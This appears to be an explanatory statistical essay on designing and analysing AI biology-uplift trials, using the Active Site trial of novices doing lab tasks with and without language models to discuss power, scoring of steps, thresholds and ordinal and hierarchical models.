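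Completion can be easier to study than a single step. If the tool helps equally at all ten steps and the steps are independent, about 90 people per arm are enough to detect the gain in completion, a quarter of the number needed for any one step. But in the earlier example where the tool helps only the weaker half of participants, completion rises from 30.6% to 36.0%, and detecting that takes about 1,300 people per arm.

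### Why the trial fell short

The sample-size formula assumes a z-test, which treats the difference between two success rates as approximately normal. This approximation is poor when very few finish, so the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which considers every way the finishers could have fallen into the two arms by chance.

Fisher's test is conservative with small numbers. With nine finishers, at least eight would have to be in the model arm for a significant result, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. Seven would not be enough, because seven or more would land there by chance about 9% of the time. A standard correction to the sample-size formula for Fisher's test raises the planned sample from 75 to about 84 per arm. It raises the sample needed to detect a doubling of a 6.6% completion rate from about 350 to 380 per arm. The change of test therefore affected the required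 sample size much less than the low completion rate did. It also did not change the conclusion, because the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759.

Hong and colleagues say the tasks may have been much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested. They also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. But they describe cell culture as much easier than anticipated, because people had expected it to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor, although their own planning figure for that task was nearly right.

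### Power calculated after the trial

Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's power afterwards, using the 6.6% completion rate observed in the internet arm. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise completion to 12.3%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to 17.4%. Fisher's test would have had less power. With five finishers expected among 76 people in the internet arm, its power is about 24% for the smaller effect and 59% for the larger.

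Statisticians often object to calculating power after a study. The simplest version assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" depends only on the P value, so it adds no information. In a one-sided z-test at the 5% level, a P value of 0.05 gives 50% observed power, and a higher P value gives less. The observed power for the Active Site result would be about 2%, which adds nothing to the finding that the model arm did slightly worse.

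Active Site instead calculated power for effects it specified. Hoenig and Heisey also object to using such calculations to interpret a non-significant result. Suppose two trials of the same size find the same non-significant difference between arms, but individual outcomes vary less in one of them. That trial has the lower P value, so it provides more evidence of an effect. It also has more power to detect any given effect, so someone who treats high power and a non-significant result as evidence of no effect would wrongly conclude that it provides stronger evidence of no effect than the other trial. In another of their examples, the estimated effect is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, yet the data are still compatible with that effect because the interval includes it.

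The Active Site calculation doesn't use the results from the model arm, so it would have given the same 36% and 73% if 13 people in that arm had finished instead of four. The confidence interval, which uses both arms, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The smaller of the two effects, a risk ratio of 1.9, is well inside that interval, and the larger, 2.65, is just outside it.

Power calculated before a trial can be a poor guide to its result. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* gives the example of CLEAR, a kidney cancer trial designed to detect a hazard ratio of 0.714, meaning that the rate of disease progression or death would be 71.4% of the rate in the comparison group. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.39, a much larger benefit than the one used to calculate the trial's power.

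Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that calculating power after a study is not automatically invalid, and criticises the habit of trusting any calculation made beforehand while distrusting later ones. Active Site's figures show how little chance a study of this size has of detecting a doubling when about 7% of people finish unaided. This is useful for planning another trial, but it is not evidence about whether the models helped.

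### A doubling and a 21.6-point gain

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is small or that the study could not measure it well. Which of these applies to the Active Site trial depends on whether we look at the risk ratio or the risk difference. The interval for the ratio includes a doubling of completion, but the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. That excludes both the 21.6-point gain the team had planned for and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' median predictions.

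The data exclude the planned effect when it is expressed as a difference in percentage points, but not when it is expressed as a ratio of about 2.1, because the starting rate was so low. Doubling 18.8% would add 18.8 points, but doubling 6.6% adds only 6.6, which is just inside the interval for the difference.

We can therefore reasonably conclude that the models did not help an extra fifth of participants finish under the conditions of this trial. But they might add more than a few percentage points among people with more time or better preparation. If 30% of such people could finish unaided, doubling that rate would add 30 points, and the trial's interval for the ratio includes a doubling.

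The interval for the difference can also be narrow because the task is too hard. If nobody in either arm had finished, the same method would have given an interval of about ±5 points. That result would rule out a large gain under those conditions, but we couldn't tell from it whether the tool helps people who have some chance of finishing.

Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible can use an *equivalence test*. They first decide how large an effect would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If Active Site had set a limit of 10 points in either direction, its result would have passed, with an interval of −9.9 to +6.9. The result would have failed with a limit of 5 points, or with a limit of a twofold increase in the ratio. Researchers need to set the limit before seeing the results, or they can choose one that gives the answer they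 want.

### Remedies and their costs

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies. A pilot with 20 people would have about a 62% chance of producing at most one finisher if the true completion rate were 6.6%, and about a 9% chance if it were 18.8%. So few finishers would have been a useful warning, although one finisher out of 20 is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 25%. The pilot would also need to last as long as the trial, and 20 people is an eighth of the number Active Site enrolled.

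Planners who recruit participants in waves can check the completion rate during the trial. If they look only at the combined rate for both arms, they can increase the sample without learning whether the tool seems to be working. Active Site could not do this because it assigned all participants in a single batch. Recruiting in waves takes longer, and the language models may change between waves.

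Hong and colleagues also suggest giving participants more time. The RNA quantification task, for example, did not open until session 23 of 39. But more time could hide some of the benefit. Half of the model arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet arm by about day 45. If a tool helps partly by making people faster, the other arm will catch up in a long enough trial, and researchers should then compare how quickly people finish. A longer trial also costs more and gives participants more time to drop out.

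An easier criterion raises the number of successes. If 20% of the internet arm could meet it, detecting a doubling would take about 90 people per arm instead of 350. But a tool that doubles the success rate on an easier criterion may not double it on the original one. Easing the criterion also helps only up to a point, because no tool can double a success rate that is already above 50%.

The team could also have chosen a different primary outcome. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes cancer trials that use the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies as the primary outcome and overall survival as a secondary one, because an effect on progression may appear sooner and be easier to detect. In an uplift study, the primary outcome could be success at one task, or an ordinal measure of how far each person got.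 But detecting a gain from 55.3% to 68.8%, the difference observed in cell culture, would still take about 220 people per arm for 90% power. A measure of progress is a good substitute for completion only if people who get further are more likely to finish.

### Turning a graded result into pass or fail

Completion is a pass-or-fail outcome. Drug trials also create such outcomes when they turn a graded measurement, such as weight loss, into a count of "responders" who pass a threshold. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many more participants a trial needs when it does this. In their simplest example, outcomes in both groups follow a normal distribution, and the treatment raises the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting the difference in averages with 90% power takes 526 people per group.

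A study that compares pass rates needs the fewest people when the threshold is midway between the two averages, so that 54% pass with the treatment and 46% without it. Even then, it needs 827 people per group, about 60% more than it would need to compare the averages. If only 2.9% and 1.8% pass, it needs 4,053 per group, nearly eight times as many as for the averages. The treatment has the same effect on the underlying measurement in both cases, but less of that effect appears in the pass rate when few people pass.

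Counting passes can lose less power when outcomes are distributed differently. For example, a treatment could make a few people much better and others worse, changing the share who pass but not the average. Snapinn and Jiang point out that counting passes can then have more power than comparing averages.

They also object to responder analyses because most thresholds are arbitrary. A 5% threshold for weight loss, for example, separates losses of 4.9% and 5.1% but groups 5.1% with 20%. Completing every step of a task is usually a less arbitrary threshold, since a person who has completed nine of ten steps may have nothing usable. Snapinn and Jiang accept that comparing pass rates is relevant when a threshold has real consequences, despite the loss of power. They generally advise testing for an effect on the graded scale, then using pass rates to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

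Researchers can also keep a pass-or-fail outcome but use the measurements behind it. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a way to do this when the criteria include a continuous measurement. It reports a gain in power equivalent to increasing the sample by more than 30%. Several criteria in the Active Site trial, such as the amount of virus produced, involved continuous measurements. The method would probably help less with participants who never submitted anything to measure.

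### When a drug must work on several outcomes

Drug regulators sometimes require success on more than one outcome, and the requirement can apply to the whole trial or to each patient. The FDA calls outcomes *co-primary* when a trial must show an effect on each of them. For example, a migraine drug may have to increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom. Researchers can instead count a patient as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom are gone, which is a conjunctive criterion like the one Active Site used.

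A trial with co-primary outcomes must show an effect on all of them, so adding outcomes reduces its power, just as adding steps reduces completion. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent outcomes, its power to show an effect on both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With 90% power for each, the overall power is 81%. For three outcomes, like the trial's core tasks, 80% power for each gives only 51% overall, and reaching 80% overall would require about 93% for each.

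Requiring an effect on every outcome takes more participants, and how many more depends on the outcomes. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives an example with a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), where 64 people per group are enough for one primary outcome and 83 for two co-primary ones. The increase can be much larger when the treatment has little effect on one of the outcomes. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* uses data from a lupus trial with four outcomes. Showing an effect on any one of them with 80% power would take 37 patients per arm, but showing an effect on all four would take 325.

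In an uplift study, gains measured separately on each task do not establish that more people will finish. A tool could help some people with cell culture and others with cloning without helping anyone complete both. The conjunctive criterion avoids this problem by counting only people who complete every task. The FDA notes that such a criterion can be efficient when a treatment's effects on a patient tend to go in the same direction, but that statistical power may suffer when they do not.

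Some people have proposed loosening the significance threshold for co-primary outcomes to make up for the lost power. The FDA rejects this because each effect must be convincing on its own. It also usually accepts a false-positive risk of only 2.5% in a one-sided test, compared with Active Site's 5%. At 2.5%, the planned trial would have needed about 92 people per arm.

The FDA worries most about approving a drug that does not work, but researchers who study dangerous uses of AI may worry more about missing a real increase in risk. Hoenig and Heisey note that, similarly, some people in product safety and environmental protection want researchers to show that a harmful effect is absent, rather than assume it is until a test detects one. Active Site would have needed about 94 people per arm to cut its chance of missing the planned effect from 10% to 5%.

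## Dividing the chain into steps and scoring them

Enrolling hundreds more people is expensive, so researchers have good reason to learn more from participants who do not finish. Step scores make this possible, but researchers must first decide which steps to count, how finely to divide them, whether to accept participants' own reports, how good a result must be to pass, and how much weight to give each step. In the Active Site trial, some of these decisions changed which arm was ahead.

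### The trial's 22 steps

Hong and colleagues divided cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification into five steps each, and molecular cloning into seven. Many participants never made anything that could be tested, because they first had to work out an approach and identify the right materials. The early steps record progress of this kind. The 22 steps rest on four sorts of evidence:

| Task | Participant reported starting | Participant took an action, right or wrong | Participant requested the right materials | Test of a product or result | Total |
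|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Molecular cloning | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Virus production | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| RNA quantification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All four | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 22 |

The self-reported starts are the weakest evidence, because someone who knows they have a chatbot may feel ready to start sooner without being any better at the task. But the model arm's lead does not depend on them. It led at 21 of the 22 steps, at 17 of the 18 that were not self-reported, and at 11 of the 12 that remained after the six actions were also excluded. It led at eight of the nine steps that involved a test.

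Scoring actions can also be misleading. People in the model arm made their first request for cloning materials sooner than people in the internet arm, but the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates. Scoring only the first request would have shown a benefit that mostly disappeared at the next step.

Participants can report their own results if staff check them, as staff did for cloning and RNA quantification. In cloning, however, participants had to analyse their own product before submitting it for assessment, so someone who had made the right product without realising it could have received no credit.

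### How finely to divide, and how to add up

A lead can look more impressive when the work is divided into more steps. If we count only final success at the four tasks after the warm-up, the model arm led at three. It also led at three of the four milestones the team had registered in advance. With the finer division into 22 steps, it led at 21, although these are the same 153 people doing the same work. Because an early lead tends to carry through a task, those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

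The way tasks are divided into steps also affects an average score. If each step earned one point, cloning would contribute seven of the 22 points and the other tasks five each, only because the team had divided cloning into more steps. A participant who reported starting virus production, requested materials and got the right ones would have three points out of five before making anything. In cell culture, which had no steps for requesting materials, a participant would earn one point out of five for reporting a start and would have to work with the cells to earn the next.

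Hong and colleagues' statistical models use the furthest step each participant reached in each task, rather than a sum of points. This method assumes that the steps are in the right order, though not that they are equally important, and the order is doubtful for virus production.

A division can also be too coarse. The second-to-last cloning step was to make at least one of two required products with no more than ten errors. The last was to make both with no errors. In the model arm, 22 people reached the first of these steps and 12 reached the second, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet arm. The last step required both a second product and perfect matches, so we cannot tell from these counts which requirement people failed to meet. An extra step for making one perfect product would have helped to separate the two.

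### Where to set the threshold

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that differences were easier to detect at single tasks and steps because success rates there were closer to 50%. This is right if the tool multiplies success rates by a similar ratio everywhere. With the sample-size formula used to plan the trial, detecting a 25% relative increase takes about 270 people per arm if the success rate without the tool is 50%, and about 4,300 if it is 6.6%. But if the tool adds a fixed number of percentage points, the difference is harder to detect when success rates are near 50%. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 420 people per arm starting from 50%, and about 170 starting from 6.6%.

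An easy threshold is therefore useful mainly when planners expect a constant ratio. Many participants must also be likely to reach it, which was not true of most of the trial's milestones. The percentages below come from Hong and colleagues, and the counts are the whole numbers that match those percentages.

| Task | Milestone, with models (of 77) | Milestone, internet only (of 76) | Success, with models | Success, internet only |
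|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 (75.3%) | 49 (64.5%) | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 (28.6%) | 18 (23.7%) | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 10 (13.0%) | 10 (13.2%) | 14 | 9 |
| RNA quantification | 14 (18.2%) | 7 (9.2%) | 8 | 5 |

None of the differences in milestone rates is statistically significant. The closest to significance is RNA quantification, where twice as many people reached the milestone with the models as without them (P = 0.084).

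Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the milestones came relatively late in each task, at the sixth of seven steps in cloning and the fourth of five in the RNA task. In cloning, 113 of the 153 participants did not reach the milestone, and they are all counted the same, whether they never asked for materials or made a product and had it analysed. The cell culture milestone came earlier, at the third of five steps, but 95 of the 107 people who reached it went on to succeed, so it added only 12 people to those already counted as successes.

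A planner can avoid this problem by running a pilot and placing a milestone where participants tend to get stuck. If nearly everyone who passes a milestone also finishes the task, passing the milestone and finishing the task measure almost the same thing.

### Deciding before or after seeing the data

The team registered the milestones before the trial but describes its findings about progress through the procedures as exploratory. Setting the steps in advance stops researchers from choosing divisions that make one arm look better, but it also makes a badly chosen threshold harder to correct.

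The trial's criteria changed at three different points:

- On the second day, after few people had passed the liquid-handling warm-up, the team added an easier milestone that let participants move on. People who still had not reached it by day 10 could move on anyway.
- Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, the team cut the required amount of DNA to a fifth of the original, because the supplied kits could not produce more.
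- After the trial, but before learning who was in which arm, the team cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original.

The second change is the easiest to defend because the team made it before there were any cloning results. The team made the first change in response to early results, but applied it equally to both arms. That change also let participants fail the warm-up and still succeed later.

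The third change needs more care, because moving a threshold after the measurements exist can change the comparison between arms by chance, even if the team does not know who is in which arm. This is especially likely when only 23 people pass. The simplest safeguard is to publish the result under both thresholds.

### A milestone that people could skip

A milestone in a task chain should be something that everyone who finishes has passed. This was true by definition for three of the four tasks. Success at cell culture, for example, required three consecutive successful rounds of growth, and the milestone was the first of them. The definitions did not guarantee this for virus production, where the milestone depended on how many cells showed a fluorescent marker, a sign that they had taken up the supplied DNA, but success depended on how much virus the sample contained.

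In the model arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without it. Dropouts do not explain this, because among the 64 regular attenders in that arm, 13 succeeded and only ten reached the milestone. Among the 64 regular attenders in the internet arm, nine succeeded and ten reached the milestone. All nine could therefore have reached it, but we cannot tell from the totals whether they did.

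One likely reason is that the milestone was too strict relative to the final criterion. It required more than 25% of cells to show the marker, and a participant could evidently produce enough virus with fewer. The team also loosened the final criterion after the trial and reported no matching change to the milestone, which alone could have let participants meet the final criterion without passing the milestone. Some measurements may also have been wrong, because the marker is only an indirect sign of what happened in the cells.

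For the step analysis, Hong and colleagues used a marker threshold of 5% instead of the registered 25%. The lower threshold is a more plausible intermediate step, since fewer people would succeed without passing it. But it also changes the comparison, because the model arm was very slightly behind at 25% and ahead at 5%. With the registered threshold, the model arm would have led at 20 of 22 steps, including seven of the nine that involved a test.

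The overall pattern would still favour the models, but the case shows that a single threshold can matter a lot when few people reach a step. Before using a milestone as a step, researchers can check how many people passed the later criterion without passing the earlier one. If more than a few did, researchers can lower the threshold, as Hong and colleagues did, or score the two criteria separately without assuming an order.

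### Requesting the right materials and using them

The scoring problem that mattered most was in cloning. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. By this coding, choosing materials was easy and 44 people failed at the lab work.

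Some commentators took the trial's results as evidence that *tacit knowledge* matters, meaning the know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot easily get from text. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. A November 2026 reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND makes the second explanation more plausible than the original coding suggested.

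Rodriguez and colleagues examined what the 60 people had requested and found that many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. The original coding counted these requests as correct, so a participant could pass the step without knowing which pieces to use, just as a student could pass a multiple-choice question by ticking several answers.

The researchers used laboratory notebooks to recode each person by the materials in their last attempt at assembly. They chose this part of the task because later success depended on it, they expected language models to be able to help with it, and they could check the outcome fairly easily. The recoding changes the number of people who passed each stage:

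| Stage in the model arm | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Right materials and right method | not scored | 29 |
| Succeeded at cloning | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

Forty-eight people requested materials and failed. The original coding placed four of these failures at the choice of materials and 44 at the bench. After recoding, 27 people had used the wrong materials and four the wrong method, while the other 17 had failed with a combination that could have worked. Thus 31 of the 48 failures, nearly two-thirds, now come before the hands-on stage.

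However, the bench work is still the hardest single stage. After recoding, 55% of people chose the right materials, 88% of those also chose the right method, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench. Perfect help with choosing both materials and method could roughly double the number of successes, from 12 to about 25, if the other 31 people then did as well at the bench as the 29 who had chosen both correctly. The gain would be smaller if those 31 were weaker participants in general. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise give the hands-on success rate as *up to* 41%, because nobody knows how the people with the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. With only 29 people, the rate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 26% to 59%.

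Recoding by the last attempt can also misidentify the step where someone failed. A person who used the right materials, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong materials would count as having failed at the choice of materials. Someone who found the right combination in the final week but ran out of time would count as having failed at the bench. Recording every attempt would help separate these cases. The original analysis had instead credited each person with the furthest step they ever reached, which gives more chances to people who work faster.

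The transcripts contain several consequential mistakes by the models, though a participant could also end up with the wrong materials by asking a poor question or ignoring a good answer. The models did much worse with low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. Hong and colleagues had similarly found that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, recalls that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". So some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure at a task done entirely on a computer.

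These counts cover only the model arm, so they show where people failed but can't be used to estimate uplift. The fourteen people in the internet arm who succeeded at cloning also had to choose materials. The models made no difference at this stage if the internet arm chose wrongly just as often, and they did harm if it chose better. To find out, researchers would need to recode the notebooks from both arms by the same rule, preferably without knowing which arm each notebook came from.

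Giving each step one point is also a problem because some steps predict success much better than others. In the recoded data, 16% of all participants in the model arm succeeded at cloning, compared with only 20% of those who requested materials but 36% of those who used the right ones. Researchers could use rates like these from a pilot to set weights, as long as they fix the weights before the main trial.

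### Steps that nobody reached

Someone who fails at one step usually has no score for the next. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI models plan cloning work, has the same problem. It runs each plan through a simulator that reports the first error serious enough to stop the work. The paper notes that this does not show whether the later steps would have succeeded, and that how often each kind of failure occurs depends on the route a model chooses, because different routes involve different steps.

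Both problems apply to people. If half of the participants fail at choosing materials, we learn nothing from that first error about their skill at the bench, and removing it may only reveal another error. A list of steps fits best when everyone follows the route its designers had in mind, because a participant who reaches the goal another way may skip some steps without failing at anything.

Researchers can score later steps on more people by giving anyone who gets stuck a working product to continue with. The ready-made DNA for virus production in the Active Site trial and the expert help in the Los Alamos pilot both had this effect. These scores show who can do each step, but researchers should separately record who finished without help, since participants who needed it would not have completed every step on their own.

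### Rubrics and critical errors

When participants write a plan instead of carrying it out, no instrument can test the result, so graders use a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer must contain. A 2024 OpenAI study, which Hong and colleagues cite as earlier research on written planning, scored the stages of a biological threat separately. Separate scores can show where a model helps, but the average for each stage does not show whether any one person had a workable answer for every stage.

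Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric of key steps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports eight to ten people per group and names the consultancy Deloitte as the grader. Outside graders have less reason to favour a particular result, but with groups this small, a few unusually good or bad plans can change the average a lot.

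A rubric can also give a high score to a plan that would not work. Suppose it has ten equally weighted items, four of them essential. One plan gets everything right except an essential item and scores 90%. Another gets all four essential items and three others right and scores 70%, but it is the only one of the two that could succeed. Graders can avoid this problem by marking as *critical* any error that would by itself make the whole plan fail. This applies a conjunctive criterion to the essential items only.

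Anthropic has since counted critical failures in trials where participants write virology protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluations in the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had a higher count than the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of about one failure may reflect the participants or the graders as much as the model.

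Counting critical failures gives researchers something to compare when every protocol fails, but the counts are easy to misread. A fall from 6.6 to 4.3 cuts critical failures by about a third. If they occurred independently and at a constant average rate, e^(−6.6) = 0.1% of protocols would have none in the first case and e^(−4.3) = 1.4% in the second. A flawless protocol would be about ten times more likely, but there would probably still be none in a trial with ten people in each group. Real failures are likely to cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make flawless ones more common than this calculation suggests.

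The count also depends on which errors graders consider critical and how finely they divide them. One misunderstanding that affects three parts of a protocol could count as one failure or three. Graders need a rule for such cases before they start. Having two graders score the same protocols independently would show how much the count depends on the grader.

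## Analysing how far participants got

Once researchers have settled on the steps, they can give each participant a level for the furthest step reached. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues used levels from 0 (never started) to 5 (succeeded). Level 4 is further than level 3, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between levels 1 and 2. Statisticians call such a scale *ordinal*. Averaging the levels would treat all the gaps as equal, so researchers usually compare the arms with a method that uses only the order.

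### One odds ratio for every step

Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, describe the *proportional-odds model* as the most common method for trials with ordinal outcomes. It splits the scale at each step in turn, into people who got at least that far and people who did not. Each split is a *cut-point*, so a scale from 0 to 5 has five of them. If Y is the furthest step a person reached, then for each step k

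log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = α_k + βx

where x is 1 for people with the tool and 0 for people without it. The term α_k is the log odds of reaching step k without the tool, and it falls along the chain as people drop out. The term β is the same for every k. The model therefore assumes that the tool multiplies the odds by the same amount, e^β, at every cut-point. This amount is the *common odds ratio*.

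Suppose the common odds ratio is 1.5. Suppose also that a single scale includes both the cell culture milestone, which 64.5% of the trial's internet arm reached, and success at all three core tasks, which 6.6% achieved. The model then gives these rates with the tool:

- milestone: the odds rise from 0.645/0.355 = 1.82 to 2.73, and the rate rises to 2.73/3.73 = 73.2%
- all three tasks: the odds rise from 0.066/0.934 = 0.071 to 0.106, and the rate rises to 0.106/1.106 = 9.6%

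The model assumes that the tool has the same effect throughout, but the gain is 8.7 percentage points at the milestone and only 3.0 at the end. In an arm of 77 people, that is about seven more people reaching the milestone and two more finishing. Someone comparing percentage points might conclude that the tool stops helping towards the end. Risk ratios give the opposite impression, because they rise from 1.13 at the milestone to 1.45 at the end.

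An odds ratio for "getting further" is easier to picture as the probability that a random person from one group gets further than a random person from the other. *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (Harrell, 2022) shows that the odds ratio agrees almost perfectly with the Wilcoxon statistic, which researchers can convert into this probability. For an odds ratio of 1.5, the probability is about 57%, counting ties as half, provided that participants are spread over many levels.

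Reducing the scale to a single cut-point lowers statistical power, as counting responders does in drug trials. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (2022), the protocol for a review of such trials, cites a finding by Armstrong and Sloan that this raises the variance of the odds ratio by 25–50%. A study would then need roughly 25–50% more people to reach the same precision.

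### When the effect changes along the chain

The assumption of a single odds ratio fails if a tool helps people start but does not help them finish. A simple check is to calculate the odds ratio separately at each cut-point. The published counts from the trial allow this at two cut-points for three of the tasks:

| Task | Odds ratio at the milestone | Odds ratio at success |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.68 | 1.79 |
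| Molecular cloning | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| RNA quantification | 2.19 | 1.65 |

The two odds ratios are close for cell culture but fall on opposite sides of 1 for cloning. We would expect the cloning result if the models helped people get near the end and then hindered them or left them stuck, but few people got that far. A rough test of whether the two cloning odds ratios differ gives a P value of about 0.1, and we singled out cloning only because the lead disappeared there. The counts are compatible with a single modest odds ratio.

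Moderate variation in the odds ratio between cut-points does little harm. In a simulation in *Estimation of the odds ratio in a proportional odds model* (2021), the true odds ratios ranged from 1.34 to 1.62, and the model estimated 1.48, which is a fair summary because the treatment helped at every level.

The summary can mislead more seriously when the most important cut-point is one that few people reach. Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* that the common odds ratio is a weighted average of the odds ratios at the separate cut-points. A step that nearly everyone fails gets little weight in that average. Suppose a tool raises the share of people reaching a milestone from 50% to 67%, but 6.6% of people finish the task with or without it. Fitting the model to these two cut-points gives a common odds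 ratio of about 1.8. The fitted completion rates are 4.8% without the tool and 8.4% with it, although the true rate is 6.6% in both arms.

RESCUEicp, a trial of surgery to relieve pressure after brain injury, is a real case of opposite effects. Long and colleagues report that the common odds ratio significantly favoured surgery (P = 0.0058). Yet surgery seems to have left more patients in a vegetative state or with severe disability, and fewer surgery patients made a good recovery. Long and colleagues call the common odds ratio potentially misleading here, and recommend always publishing how many people in each group ended at each level.

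Statisticians disagree about whether a failed assumption also makes the significance test unreliable. The completed review, *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, lists false positives among the possible consequences. Long and colleagues argue that the test remains valid, because if the treatment does nothing, both groups have the same distribution, every odds ratio is 1, and the assumption holds. Their argument is correct for testing whether the tool had any effect on how far participants got, but not for testing whether it had any effect on finishing. In the example with an odds ratio of 1.8, a large enough trial would produce a significant result, but it would be wrong to take that as evidence that more participants finished.

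Researchers also should not choose their main test based on a preliminary test of the assumption. Long and colleagues simulated a version of this strategy, and it raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

A *partial proportional-odds model* relaxes the assumption by letting the tool's odds ratio differ between cut-points. Selman and colleagues compared several versions in simulations and found that the fully flexible one performed poorly when some levels contained few people. Their smallest simulated trial had 1,500 participants, about ten times as many as Active Site's. They recommend a more restricted version, which allows a different odds ratio only at the highest level, when researchers suspect in advance that a tool helps with everything except finishing. Even this version cannot make up for a shortage of finishers, because the separate odds ratio for the last step depends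 almost entirely on them.

### The trial's results by step

Hong and colleagues used Bayesian methods to fit a separate proportional-odds model to each of the four tasks that followed the warm-up. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a starting assumption about plausible effects, called a *prior*, to calculate the probability that a claim about the effect is true, called a *posterior probability*. The posterior probability that the odds ratio was above 1, meaning that people with the models tended to get further, ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks.

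The team chose priors that put only weak limits on the effect. With these priors, the posterior probability is roughly one minus the one-sided P value, so the range corresponds to P values between about 0.19 and 0.04. This is some evidence of a benefit in each task, but not strong evidence. The odds that the models help are at least four to one even for cloning, where fewer people in the model arm succeeded. Most of the information in that task comes from its earlier steps.

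The model arm's lead at 21 of the 22 steps looks more striking. If each step were an independent coin toss, an arm chosen in advance would lead at 21 or more steps about once in 180,000 trials.

Coin tosses are a poor comparison because an early lead tends to persist through the later steps of a task. Suppose one arm has ten more people start a five-step task than the other, and both arms then lose the same number at each step. The first arm leads by ten at all five steps, even though the arms differed only at the start. In the trial, if the models had made no difference, the arm ahead at the cell culture milestone would still have been ahead at the end of that task about 82% of the time, rather than 50%. The lead would have switched arms between the last two cloning steps more than a fifth of the time, so the one reversal is also unremarkable.

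At the other extreme, if we treat each task as a single coin toss, the model arm would lead on all four tasks by chance one time in 16. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between one in 16 and one in 180,000, and probably much nearer to one in 16. Even one in 16 may overstate the evidence, because each person's results are linked across tasks.

### Pooling the five tasks

Only nine people finished the core tasks, but the 153 participants had 279 successes across all five tasks, 150 with the models and 129 without them. Hong and colleagues used all of these successes in a *hierarchical model*, which they added after the trial because completion rates were so low. In outline, the model is

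log odds of success = difficulty of the task + effect of the models on that task + skill of the person

The last term is a *participant effect*, a single value for each person that applies to all five tasks. It prevents the analysis from treating five results from one able participant as five independent pieces of evidence.

The word "hierarchical" refers to the effects on the tasks. Analysing each task alone would ignore what the other four suggest, while assuming one effect for all five would ignore real differences between them. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. It assumes that the effects vary around a shared average, and pulls each estimate towards that average. In the simplest version, the weight on a task's own data is

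τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the task's estimate and τ is how much the true effects vary between tasks.

The observed odds ratios for the five tasks are 1.30 for liquid handling, 1.79 for cell culture, 0.82 for cloning and 1.65 for both virus production and RNA quantification. Their precision-weighted average is about 1.4. Suppose τ is 0.3 on the log scale. The standard error for cloning is 0.43, so its own data get a weight of about a third and its odds ratio moves from 0.82 to about 1.18, which turns an observed disadvantage into an estimated benefit. Cell culture has a smaller standard error, 0.34, so its own data get more weight and its odds ratio moves from 1.79 to about 1.56. The adjusted odds ratios illustrate the method and are not the trial's published estimates.

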